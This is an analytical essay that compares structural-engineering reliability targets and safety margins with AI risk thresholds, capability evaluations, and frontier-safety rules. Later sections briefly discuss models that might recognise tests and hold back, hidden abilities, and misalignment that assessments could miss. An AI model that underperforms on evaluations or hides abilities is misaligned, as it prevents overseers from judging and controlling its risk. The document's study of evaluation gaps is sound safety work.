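Their severity-aware index, β_S, expresses this shortfall on the same scale as β. They divide the average shortfall by the standard deviation of g, the gap between strength and load, and then find the β at which a normally distributed gap would have the same result:

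φ(β_S)/Φ(−β_S) − β_S = average shortfall / standard deviation of g

Here φ is the height of the normal curve. If g is normal, β_S equals β. For the milder structure, the right-hand side is 0.73 and β_S is only about 0.2. For the other structure, the right-hand side is 1.42. The equation then has no solution, because a normal distribution with a positive β cannot produce a value above 0.80. Leblouba and colleagues treat a missing β_S as a warning of extreme failures.

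The index works better as a supplement to β than as a target. It depends only on the depth of failure, so a structure that fails once in a million years can score the same as one that fails every decade. Depth is also a poor measure of harm, since a floor that collapses under a 10% overload may kill as many people as one that collapses under a 20% overload. The JCSS table accounts for severity more directly by setting a higher β where failure would have worse consequences.

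### Proposed targets for AI

Engineers can argue about whether 4.7 is too strict because their codes state a number, but AI developers have mostly not stated one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of companies' published safety policies, scores one company 4% on setting a risk tolerance. The company had promised to bring risk to an "appropriate" or "acceptable" level but had not defined either word. The assessment recommends that the company state the maximum risk it will accept in each domain, ideally as a probability and a severity.

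Koessler and colleagues give several reasons for setting numerical risk thresholds. A risk threshold concerns the harm itself, whereas a capability threshold may restrict an ability that turns out to be harmless. Companies can measure the risks from cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same unit, such as expected deaths, and so avoid spending heavily on one while neglecting the other. Committing to a number in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable.

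Their main reservation is still that the estimates are unreliable, because there are few past incidents to learn from and the worst outcomes are rare. A fixed threshold also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. One remedy is to have separate assessors estimate each step towards a biological attack, so that no single assessor controls the final figure.

Safety targets from other industries could be copied, but they vary enormously. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, British rules on transporting dangerous substances treat an annual probability above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable, according to a survey cited by Koessler and colleagues. Swiss rules for fixed installations and tunnels set this limit at 1 in a billion.

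*Responsible Scaling* (Anderson-Samways, Ee et al., 2024), a study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), compares Anthropic's 2023 safety policy with British government guidance. It uses a 2016 survey of other industries for numerical risk limits. The highest annual probability that regulators tolerated for an event with at least 1,000 deaths ranged from 1 in 10,000, a 1991 British limit that the regulator later tightened, to 1 in 10 billion, for hazardous facilities in the Czech Republic. These limits correspond to β values from 3.7 to 6.4. The probability that regulators considered broadly acceptable was usually a hundred times lower than the highest they tolerated.

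Anthropic's policy sorted models into safety levels, with stricter precautions at each level. Anderson-Samways and colleagues tentatively suggest that a model should enter the highest level, ASL-4, when its risk before safeguards exceeds a limit in that range, and the level below when its risk exceeds a hundredth of that limit. Under Anthropic's own provisional rule, a model would reach ASL-4 when AI became the main source of risk in an area such as biological weapons. The study cites an estimate that, without AI, the chance of a bioweapons disaster with more than 1,000 deaths is above 1% per year. AI could therefore add about 1% per year before the rule took effect, which is a hundred times the highest limit in the survey. If the risk without AI rose to 10%, the risk from AI would also have to reach 10% before the rule took effect. A limit on the absolute increase in risk avoids this problem.

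*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) reports on a meeting of experts at Oxford that discussed dividing AI systems into tiers by expected harm, stated as an X% chance of Y harm. For example, an 85% chance of insignificant harm or a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable, while a 95% chance of insignificant harm or a 5% chance of serious harm might not be. These figures only show the format, and the memo leaves the real cut-offs to public deliberation and governments. Caputo and colleagues would also add a safety margin to each tier that grows with the measurement error and the severity of the risk. This is close to the margin rule in the EU's code of practice, which a later section covers.

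### A severity without a probability

American state laws now define what counts as a catastrophe. *California Senate Bill 53* (AGORA, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

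Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that New York's original law set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries. The governor signed the final version in March 2026. It takes effect in January 2027 and adopts California's figure of 50. Illinois followed in July 2026 with a definition that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls virtually identical.

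None of these definitions includes a tolerable probability. A 1% chance per year of 51 deaths is surely material, but the laws don't specify whether a 1 in 10,000 chance is. California and New York leave large developers to define and publish their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, as the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* shows. Building codes, by contrast, don't leave the choice of β to each builder.

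The laws do partly settle what a model's risk should be compared with. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies measure the risk their models add against inconsistent baselines. California and New York exclude the risk from information that is already public in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model). A developer therefore cannot discount the risk from dangerous information just because a competitor's model already provides it.

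### Testing the structural sources on AI

Past practice provides little guidance for AI. The use of AI by more than a billion people is weak evidence of how much catastrophic risk they would accept. Most have no way of knowing the risk, and the victims of an AI-assisted attack may never have used the model. Tolerance of last year's models is also a poor guide to tolerance of this year's, which can do more.

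One problem with cost-benefit analysis is that the costs and benefits fall on different people. Suppose safeguards costing $10 million a year would divide the annual probability of a $1 trillion disaster by 2.7. Vrouwenvelder's formula, applied to a single year, gives a best probability of 1 in 100,000. But a company worth $10 billion can't lose more than $10 billion. If it counts only its own losses, its best probability is 1 in 1,000, a hundred times higher.

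The benefits of an AI system are also harder to account for than those of a building. Extra steel doesn't reduce the number of people who can use an office, but an operating limit on an AI system often works by restricting who can use it, so some people lose the help it would have given them. Maritime regulators have borrowed a benefit-to-risk ratio from aviation and used company revenue to measure the benefit, but Koessler and colleagues note that revenue may not reflect benefits such as scientific advances. Caputo and colleagues want to include benefits eventually, but recommend concentrating on harm until researchers can compare the two.

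Even with good estimates, AI models would often fall outside the JCSS table. A model that cost $100 million to develop and caused $1 billion in damage, the threshold in California's definition, would have a ρ of 11. The advice to accept a lower β when uncertainty is large also shouldn't apply to AI. It makes sense for earthquakes because engineers cannot remove their scatter. Better testing could reduce much of the uncertainty about an AI model, and a weaker target would reward developers for not doing that testing.

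Limits on the risk to life seem the most promising of the three, since they need neither a long record of use nor an estimate of the benefits. But one AI failure may harm people in many countries, and the structural limits assume a smaller group of people at risk. Koessler and colleagues report that many regulators cap the risk to an individual at 1 in a million per year. That cap permits one expected death in a thousand years among 1,000 people living near a chemical plant, but 8,000 expected deaths every year among all 8 billion people on Earth. A limit for AI therefore has to cover the total harm as well as the risk to each person. If the limit depended on what a society will pay to save a life, someone would also have to choose between figures like those for the United States and Mali, which differ by a factor of 59.

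The limit would also have to cover all developers together because, as Caputo and colleagues point out, society bears the combined risk from all of them. American rules for rocket launches had a similar problem on a smaller scale. They once allowed a risk of 30 in a million for each of three hazards (debris, toxic gas and blast), and later replaced these separate limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three.

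A legislature could set a target by adding a maximum probability to the severity of catastrophe that state laws already define. If it allowed a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of such a catastrophe from all AI models combined, and ten developers split this equally, each would be allowed 1 in 100,000, which is the annual failure probability JCSS recommends for an ordinary office building.

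## What do the failure probabilities behind structural codes leave out?

BSI's *EN 1990* (2002), the British edition of the Eurocode that gives the general rules of design, calls its failure probabilities "notional", as does the American study of 1980. So a target β of 3.8 over 50 years doesn't mean that 1 in 14,000 buildings will collapse.

The calculation assumes that the designer understood how the structure works, that the builders followed the design, and that loads and strengths follow the chosen probability curves. JCSS says its targets apply only if quality assurance prevents gross errors, and that they are for structures "as designed (not as built)".

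### Failures that begin with a mistake

Most real failures involve human error. The Ship Structure Committee's *The Role of Human Error in Design, Construction, and Reliability* (1994) summarises the main surveys of failures of structures on land. Matousek and Schneider used the files of European insurers and engineering firms, and attributed about 75% of the cases of damage and 90% of the cost to human error. In 212 failures for which engineers were responsible, the most common cause was insufficient knowledge, at 36%.

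Eldukair and Ayyub studied 604 American failures from 1975 to 1986. Technical errors were the main source of 78%, and management errors contributed to 40%. Walker surveyed 120 building failures and attributed a third to ignorance of the loads and only 10% to random variation, which partial factors are designed to cover.

These percentages are rough. The Ship Structure Committee found no reliable, objective source of data on such errors, and each survey classified the causes differently. *Human and organizational factors influencing structural safety* (Ren, Terwel and van Gelder, 2023) reviews 216 publications and reports that studies blame human error for 60–90% of failures. It criticizes investigators for often stopping there, without asking whether a tight schedule or a small budget for checking led to the mistake. Still, random variation would account for half of the failures only if Walker's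 10% were too low by a factor of five.

Ellingwood, one of the American reformers, similarly argues in *Design and Construction Error Effects on Structural Reliability* (1987) that the new methods treat randomness more rationally than the old ones did, but still ignore errors in design and construction.

### Calculated and observed failure rates

If the calculation leaves out the main cause of failure, real structures should fail more often than calculated. Ren and colleagues report that many researchers have found this. But in *Comparison of the Collapse Frequency and Failure Probability of Buildings*, Proske and Schmid (2022) compared calculated probabilities from 21 publications with worldwide estimates of how often buildings collapse, and found the opposite on average. Excluding earthquakes and floods, the median calculated probability was about 1 in 94,000 per year, while the observed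 rate was about 1 in 300,000.

The calculated probability was therefore about three times the observed rate. For bridges and dams, Proske and Schmid put the ratio at around two. Proske (2019), in *Comparison of the collapse frequency and the probability of failure of bridges*, also found good agreement between the calculated and observed values for bridges, and identified accidental loads, such as those from floods, as the main cause of collapse.

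The result for buildings is weak evidence that any particular calculation is right. The calculated values ranged from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10 billion billion per year, and the 21 publications don't represent the world's buildings. The two rates also measure different events. In a calculation, failure means that one part of the structure exceeds one limit, and the building may still stand after that.

Even so, the calculated probabilities are surprisingly high. If human error causes 75% of collapses, all other causes together account for only about 1 collapse per 1.2 million buildings per year. The median calculated probability, which excludes human error, is 13 times as high. The different meanings of failure explain some of this gap, but real buildings probably also have reserves of strength that the calculations leave out.

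### Hidden safety

Engineers call these reserves hidden safety. Teichgräber (2024), in *On the edge of structural code development*, traces the idea to conservative models, such as a code formula that overstates the load. The official snow maps in the Eurocode dispute may be an example. The structure as a whole also has reserves. Designers usually check each part separately, but in a real building neighbouring parts may take over some of the load from a weak one.

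Hidden safety can disappear even if nobody changes the safety factors. The 210 kN beam described earlier was designed for a load averaging 100 kN. If the designer had used a formula that overstates the load by 15%, the beam would have been 15% stronger and would have failed about once in 310,000 cases instead of once in 14,000.

A more accurate formula removes this reserve, but it may also reduce the uncertainty. If the designer returns to the 210 kN beam and the load scatters by 15% instead of 20%, the beam fails about once in 99,000 cases, which is still three times as often as with the crude formula.

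Teichgräber recommends recalibrating whenever a more advanced model replaces a standard one, by adding a partial factor or changing the characteristic value. The same problem arises with old bridges. When one fails the standard check, engineers often repeat the check with a more advanced model. More bridges then pass, and some may have needed the reserve that the new model removed.

### Curves that differ only in the tails

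The calculated probability also depends on the shape of the curve far from the average, where there are hardly any data. Suppose engineers test 50 beams and find an average strength of 100 kN, with a standard deviation of 10 kN. The beams will carry a load of exactly 60 kN, four standard deviations below that average.

Modeling a beam's strength with a lognormal curve instead of a normal curve with the same average and standard deviation lowers its calculated failure probability by a factor of 160, from about 1 in 32,000 to about 1 in 5 million.

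Fifty tests are too few to show which curve is right. The normal curve predicts an average of 1.1 beams weaker than 80 kN among the 50, and the lognormal curve predicts 0.7. The lognormal curve is slightly lopsided, with a skewness of 0.30, but skewness measured on 50 beams has a standard error of about 0.34 even when the true curve is symmetrical. Counting failures at 60 kN directly would take many tens of thousands of tests.

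When several curves fit equally well, JCSS's *Reliability Analysis Principles* recommends choosing the one that gives the lowest reliability. In this example, that is the normal curve. For loads, the cautious choice is usually a curve with a long upper tail.

The Eurocode's own calculations didn't always follow this advice. BSI notes that they used normal curves for variable loads for simplicity, although extreme-value curves would have been more appropriate. If a load averages 100 kN with a standard deviation of 20 kN, and the beam can carry exactly 180 kN, replacing the normal curve with a Gumbel curve, a type of extreme-value curve, raises the failure probability from 1 in 32,000 to 1 in 300.

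### Checking the design and the construction

Larger safety factors offer only a little protection against mistakes. Ren and colleagues quote the engineer D. E. Allen, who called them "essentially ineffective against most failures due to human error".

Suppose that 1 in 100 of the 210 kN beams contains a mistake that halves its strength. About 41% of these faulty beams will fail, so the overall failure rate is about 1 in 240 instead of 1 in 14,000. Making every beam 10% stronger would divide the calculated failure probability by eight, but the real rate would only fall to about 1 in 400. A checker who found three-quarters of the mistakes would reduce the real rate from 1 in 240 to about 1 in 900 without adding any steel.

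The Eurocode therefore recommends more checking where a failure would do more harm. For the least critical structures, designers may check their own work. For ordinary buildings, someone else in their organisation should check it, and for the most critical structures, a separate organisation should. The Eurocode has three similar levels for inspecting construction. BSI says that for the most critical structures these measures are normally preferable to multiplying the loads by 1.1.

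The evidence on how well checking works is mixed. Matousek and Schneider estimated that additional checks could have caught 32% of the mistakes in their survey, and that adequate checking by the next person involved could have caught many. But in a 1977 American Concrete Institute survey, only 8% of design errors were found during design, and half after the structure was in use. The survey probably understates the value of checking, because an error that a colleague corrects on a drawing is unlikely to be included in one.

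In May 2017, part of a car park under construction at Eindhoven Airport in the Netherlands collapsed. According to Ren and colleagues, the Dutch Safety Board found that the direct cause was a "failure to understand the consequences of the floor design". Partial factors allow for weaker concrete or heavier loads than expected, but they can't correct a misunderstanding of how a floor works. The project lacked an effective independent check by someone who worked out for themselves how the floor would carry its load. The board also criticised the Dutch construction industry's reluctance to learn from incidents. In 1981, Walker had already identified the same kind of misunderstanding as the main cause of structural failures.

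### Limiting the damage

Some mistakes will get past every check, so engineers also try to design structures that can survive them.

A ductile part gives warning by visibly bending or stretching before it breaks, and it keeps carrying load as it gives way. Suppose four rods hold up a platform and each carries 100 kN. If one is brittle and snaps, the other three must suddenly carry about 133 kN each. If it is ductile and starts to stretch at 90 kN, it still carries about 90 kN, so the other three share only an extra 10 kN between them.

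Redundancy gives the load another path if one part fails. If either of two cables can hold a platform by itself, and each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, both will fail in only 1 case in a million. But if a single design error could weaken both cables, the chance of losing both could be as high as 1 in 1,000. Redundancy therefore works best when the parts don't share weaknesses.

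Robustness rules limit how far a local failure can spread. For example, an engineer may remove one column from a computer model of a building and check that the floors above would stay up. This test doesn't require a probability that the column will fail, or even a reason for it to fail, so it can also protect against causes that nobody foresaw.

UNI's *Scope of FprEN 1990*, which describes the final draft of the revised Eurocode, lists robustness alongside safety, serviceability and durability. But the rules for robustness are less settled than those for partial factors. The European Commission's *Just published* (2024), which announces new technical guidance, calls design for robustness "a developing field".

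### The case for notional probabilities

A notional probability can be wrong by a factor of 100 and still lead to a sensible design. In the example of the 50 tested beams, the choice of curve changed the failure probability by a factor of 160. But if the engineer fixes β at 4 and works out the permitted load, the normal curve gives 60 kN and the lognormal curve gives 67 kN, a difference of 11%.

Notional values can also rank designs correctly. Suppose a second type of beam has the same average strength of 100 kN, but its strength scatters by 15% instead of 10%. Under a load of 60 kN, it fails about once in 260 cases with the normal curve and once in 2,500 with the lognormal. The first type fails about once in 32,000 cases with the normal curve and once in 5 million with the lognormal, so it is safer whichever curve the engineer uses. A code based on such comparisons will require extra material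 where strengths and loads are least predictable, even if engineers can't use it to predict how many buildings will collapse.

The ranking can go wrong if engineers use different curves for different designs. With the lognormal curve, a beam whose strength scatters by 12% fails about once in 79,000 cases. It would look safer than the beam with 10% scatter on the normal curve, although its strength is less predictable. JCSS's *Reliability* therefore tells engineers to use standardised types of distribution and to test any others against representative data.

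Comparisons between designs also become less reliable when some are more prone to human error than others. A notional probability can rank two ordinary steel beams fairly well, but it may understate the risk of a novel design relative to a familiar one. The same concern applies to new AI systems, which may fail in ways that testing did not cover. The engineer Alfred Pugsley listed conditions that make failures more likely, including new materials, new construction methods, unusual structural forms and inexperienced teams. He wanted engineers to rate each project on these conditions and add controls where the risk of error was high. Allen objected that the people working on a project would rate it very differently from outside experts.

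## How accurately do AI risk signals measure risk?

Structural engineers can measure the strength of steel by pulling a specimen until it breaks, but AI developers cannot measure risk so directly. They rely on test scores, which can misrepresent risk for four reasons. The testers may run too few trials (sampling error) or fail to bring out the most the model can do (under-elicitation). The test may be too easy to detect further gains in ability (saturation). Even if the testers measure ability perfectly, they may misjudge how much harm it would cause (translation error).

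### What ten trials can show

Suppose a model completes a hazardous task in 2 of 10 independent attempts, for an estimated success rate of 20%. The formula from the earlier red-team example gives a standard error of 12.6 percentage points, so a range of about two standard errors on either side of the estimate runs from −5% to 45%. A success rate can't be negative, so the formula works poorly with so few trials.

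An exact binomial interval avoids this problem. If the true success rate is p, the chance of exactly k successes in n independent attempts is

P(k) = n! / (k! (n − k)!) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The interval contains the values of p that fit the result reasonably well, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere within it. At the upper limit, 56%, a model would succeed 2 times or fewer in only 2.5% of such tests. At the lower limit, about 3%, it would succeed 2 times or more in only 2.5% of them.

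| Successes | Attempts | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 3% to 56% |
| 20 | 100 | 13% to 29% |
| 200 | 1,000 | 18% to 23% |

Each tenfold increase in attempts makes the interval about three times narrower.

Some AI risk evaluations use only ten attempts. The Decoder reports that an earlier version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos completed a cyberattack simulation from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in 3 of 10 attempts. The exact 95% confidence interval for that success rate is 7% to 65%. If two models both succeed 45% of the time, their results over ten attempts will differ by 3 or more in about a quarter of comparisons. A second model that completed the simulation in 6 of 10 attempts could therefore look twice as capable without being any better.

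If ten attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 31%. To lower that upper limit to 1 in 100,000, testers would need about 370,000 failed attempts in a row.

Repeated attempts at the same task can make a sample look bigger than it is. Suppose testers run 10 tasks 10 times each, and the model always solves 2 of them and never solves the other 8. That makes 20 successes in 100 attempts, but the testers have learned about only 10 tasks. The right interval for the model's success rate on tasks of this kind in general is still 3% to 56%. AISI allows for this in its cyber tests by randomly resampling both the tasks and the runs 1,000 times and measuring how much the result varies.

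### Scores that rise with the budget

AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, read and write text in small pieces called tokens. Testers usually cap the number of tokens an agent may use. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that success rates on AISI's short cyber tasks rose steadily as researchers raised this cap. About 8% of the tasks took at least 10 million tokens to solve, and some took up to 50 million. On public tests of software engineering, raising the cap from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%.

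A token cap affects the longest tasks most, because the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. No model AISI tested could finish it with a budget below 30 million tokens. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) relies on a study by Folkerts and colleagues that used this kind of simulation, and calls it the best public proxy for the abilities that developers' cyber thresholds describe.

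A tester who stopped every run at 10 million tokens would therefore have recorded no completions, however many runs there were. After 1,000 failures, the exact interval for the completion rate would run from 0% to 0.4%, but it would apply only to runs capped at 10 million tokens.

AISI also estimates time horizons, which measure how long a task would take a human if a model can complete it 80% of the time. For the best current models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon on cyber tasks from about 2 hours to 14. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones did, so a token cap that hid little capability a year ago may now hide a lot. A cap can also make progress look slower than it is. For models released over the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

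Like the budget, the software that connects a model to a test can affect its score. EconoTimes (2026) reports that one OpenAI model scored 62.7% on a reasoning test with the standard connecting software, but 99.9% with an adapter for the provider's models.

Under-elicitation is a bias in a known direction. Testers who give a model too few tokens or poor tools can make it look less capable than it is, but better elicitation can't bring out an ability the model lacks. If a score is still rising when the test stops, AISI treats it as a lower bound. (A score can still be too high for other reasons, for example if the model saw the answers during training.)

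The size of the bias is harder to establish, and more trials don't reduce it. Suppose a model would succeed 40% of the time with a generous budget but only 20% of the time with the tester's. The typical error of the estimate, counting both bias and noise, is

√(0.20² + 0.20 × 0.80 / n)

The error is 24 percentage points with 10 trials and 20 with 1,000. Only the second term depends on n, and the first term accounts for most of the error even with 10 trials.

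Testers can do more about the bias by running the test at several token budgets and checking whether the score levels off. On one test of health questions, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, as it can with code. If the score keeps rising, it makes sense to test at the largest budget a determined user could afford, which will grow as tokens get cheaper. Even that budget may not reveal the model's full ability if the model recognises the test and holds back, a problem covered in a later section.

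### Tests that run out of hard questions

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very difficult mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. When the test appeared in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026), an article in the Chinese outlet QbitAI, reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved. A later model could gain at most 2.4 points, even if it were far better at mathematics.

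Tests of dangerous abilities can saturate too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. In June 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model still made some mistakes, but METR (2026) could not put an upper limit on its abilities with these tasks. METR judged, partly from past trends and some information from Anthropic, that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. When METR (2026) assessed the next version, Mythos 5.1, in September, it relied mainly on background trends and information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks.

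Fixing under-elicitation can make saturation worse. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI's researchers said that removing the token cap would raise success rates so much that they could not calculate time horizons reliably.

Like under-elicitation, saturation makes a model look less capable than it is, and repeating tasks that the model already solves will not reveal its full capability. How much this matters depends on where the operating limit lies. If a developer restricts every model that scores above 50%, a score of 98% still triggers the restriction. But the developer can't use the same test to decide which restricted models need much stricter safeguards.

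The obvious remedy is a harder test, but a test can also be too hard. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models 68 open mathematical problems, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them and the other four models solved none. Those four may differ considerably in ability, but the test can't measure the difference.

Another remedy is to combine many tests into one index. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on Epoch's index, Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 162. The index still separates the best models, but it combines abilities that may matter for different harms. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 leads Astra by 167 to 164, so a developer worried about malicious code might rank the two models in the wrong order if they used the overall score.

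### From a score to an amount of harm

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) points out that capability scores are inputs to a risk model rather than its output.

In a study from December 2025, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to get from scores to an amount of harm. They modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, and calculated the expected annual harm from each as

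number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

An attack succeeds only if every necessary step does. The chance of success is therefore the chance of completing the first step, times the chance of completing the second given the first, and so on.

Human experts supplied the estimates for one of the nine models, which covers criminal groups that extort small and medium-sized companies. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They followed the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Each expert imagined attackers with an AI system that could solve a particular benchmark task. For each factor in the model, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. They discussed their reasoning in an online workshop, then revised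 their estimates individually. With ten factors and five tasks of increasing difficulty, each expert could have 50 estimates to make in each round.

The researchers put the answers into a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that feed into it. The benchmark score feeds into the chance of completing each step, the number of attackers and the other quantities. The researchers calculated the total harm with a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. Each run drew every factor from the ranges given by one randomly chosen expert.

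Taking all the factors from the same expert can make the product much less accurate, because that expert's errors may all go in the same direction. If each of the four factors could be three times too high or too low and the errors are independent, the product could be about nine times too high or too low (3 to the power √4). If one pessimistic expert overestimates all four threefold, the product is 81 times too high.

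The resulting uncertainty was large. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. At least three-quarters of the simulated values for total harm were below the average, which a small number of very high values had pulled up.

For the other eight kinds of attack, the researchers had a language model play five different experts. They also applied these simulated experts to the extortion model to compare them with the humans. Both panels gave similar estimates of the chances of success, but the humans expected a much larger increase in total harm, in some cases more than ten times as large. The choice of panel could therefore change the estimated increase in harm by a factor of ten, even with the same benchmark score and the same model of harm.

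Some answers were also hard to believe. One human expert gave a value three times lower than the figure for attackers without AI. The simulated experts' estimates implied that the AI of late 2025 reduced the harm from two of the nine kinds of attack. The researchers think this was partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the baseline did. They advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

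Even the harm without AI is uncertain. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of $500 billion a year for global cybercrime, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. If an AI model increased that harm by 1%, the increase could be from $1 billion to $10 billion a year. They chose the other values in their cyber calculation as illustrations, and found the evidence on biological risks too limited to support a numerical estimate.

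More trials would not have narrowed any of these ranges. The experts assumed that the AI system could solve the task, so their uncertainty is in addition to any sampling error in the score.

It is also unknown whether translation error makes risk estimates too high or too low. A test may exaggerate the danger if nobody is defending the system under attack. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, think realistic tests probably need active defenders, which would make the tests much more complex and expensive. Murray and colleagues may also have overestimated the risk, because they left out improvements in defence and assumed that attackers could get around a model's safeguards. But they may have underestimated it by leaving out entirely new kinds of attack, and experts may not allow enough for rare, extreme losses. A developer can't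 correct for these errors by simply raising or lowering the estimate.

A good reason to make the estimate anyway is that a numerical prediction can be shown to be wrong, as Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. If a model predicts ten times as much damage and the annual figures barely change, its builders know they have to revise it. A prediction of "significantly" more damage is much harder to check.

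### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the catastrophic risks from its models, including those from misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. The limitations it listed included the possibility that models had stronger hidden abilities, and recognised tests more often, than it believed.

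In METR's October review of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

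For anyone setting an operating limit, the most important of these findings is that assessments may miss dangerous models. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and that an assessment finds a low risk for 95% of safe models. If it also finds a low risk for 80% of dangerous models, a low-risk result reduces the chance of danger only from 10% to 8.6%. If it finds a low risk for just 10% of dangerous models, the chance falls to 1.2%. Nobody knows which of these hypothetical cases is closer to the truth, because nobody has a set of models known to be dangerous to test the methods on.

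Jurkovic and colleagues based their fairly lightweight review solely on Anthropic's internal report. They judged the risk low mainly because they considered the models' abilities limited, which is harder to establish as evaluators' tests saturate. Four months earlier, METR's own hardest tasks had failed to put an upper limit on Mythos 5's abilities.

More access to a developer's data doesn't necessarily settle how large a risk is. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk of AI automating research and development was very low. For the August report, METR received extensive non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's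 early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain.

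## What safety margins do AI developers and regulators use now?

If assessments can miss a dangerous model, operating limits need a safety margin to allow for those errors. EU rules now ask developers to include one, and several companies have tried to do so on their own. A structural engineer would ask what target each margin was derived from, which uncertainties it covers, and whether anyone has checked it against later events.

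### The EU's margin rule

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that develop the most advanced general-purpose models. They can meet these duties by following a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it. Under the code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories define risk tiers, justify their criteria for accepting a risk, and fully assess a model before putting it on the market.

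Measure 4.1 of the code requires companies to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for three kinds of uncertainty. The source of the risk may change, for example if the model gains abilities after the assessment. The assessment may be wrong, perhaps because the testers didn't bring out everything the model could do. The safeguards may fail because users find ways around them. The company must describe its margin in a report to the EU's AI Office.

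These three uncertainties are the right ones to consider, but the code only requires the margin to be "appropriate". It specifies no target probability, minimum size or method for combining the uncertainties.

The method a company uses to combine margins can decide a model's tier. Suppose a company moves a model to a higher tier when it solves 50% of a set of hazardous tasks, and a new model solves 30%. The company thinks better elicitation could add 15 points and later improvements another 10. If it adds these together, the model might reach 55% and belongs in the higher tier. If it combines them as independent random errors, the margin is √(15² + 10²), or about 18 points, and the model stays in the lower tier at 48%. Adding makes more sense here because both errors make the model look weaker than it is, but a company that treated them as independent could still say it had followed the code.

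The third uncertainty can't be measured on this scale, because a user who gets around a safeguard doesn't change how many tasks the model can solve. The company would need an estimate of risk as well as of capability.

The code lists the historical accuracy of similar assessments among the things a margin should take into account, which could lead to something closer to calibration. Suppose a company says on 20 occasions that it is 95% sure a model will stay below a certain tier for the next six months. It should expect to be wrong about once. If its confidence were justified and the cases were independent, the probability of four or more failures would be less than 2%, so four failures would be a good reason to widen the margin. Signatories already have to estimate when their models will exceed the highest tier reached so far, and they may state this as a probability distribution. They could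 use those forecasts to start a record of accuracy.

Outsiders may not see any of this, because the full reports go to the AI Office and companies have to publish summaries only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

### Buffers measured in compute

Anthropic gave an unusually explicit reason for the size of its safety margin in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023. It measured the margin in "effective compute", the amount of computation used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in training methods. Anthropic promised to test for dangerous abilities every time effective compute grew fourfold, and also every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and from better tools. It aimed for the tests to give a warning while a model would still need six times as much effective compute to reach the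 dangerous level. This sixfold buffer was larger than the fourfold interval between tests so that training could safely continue during testing.

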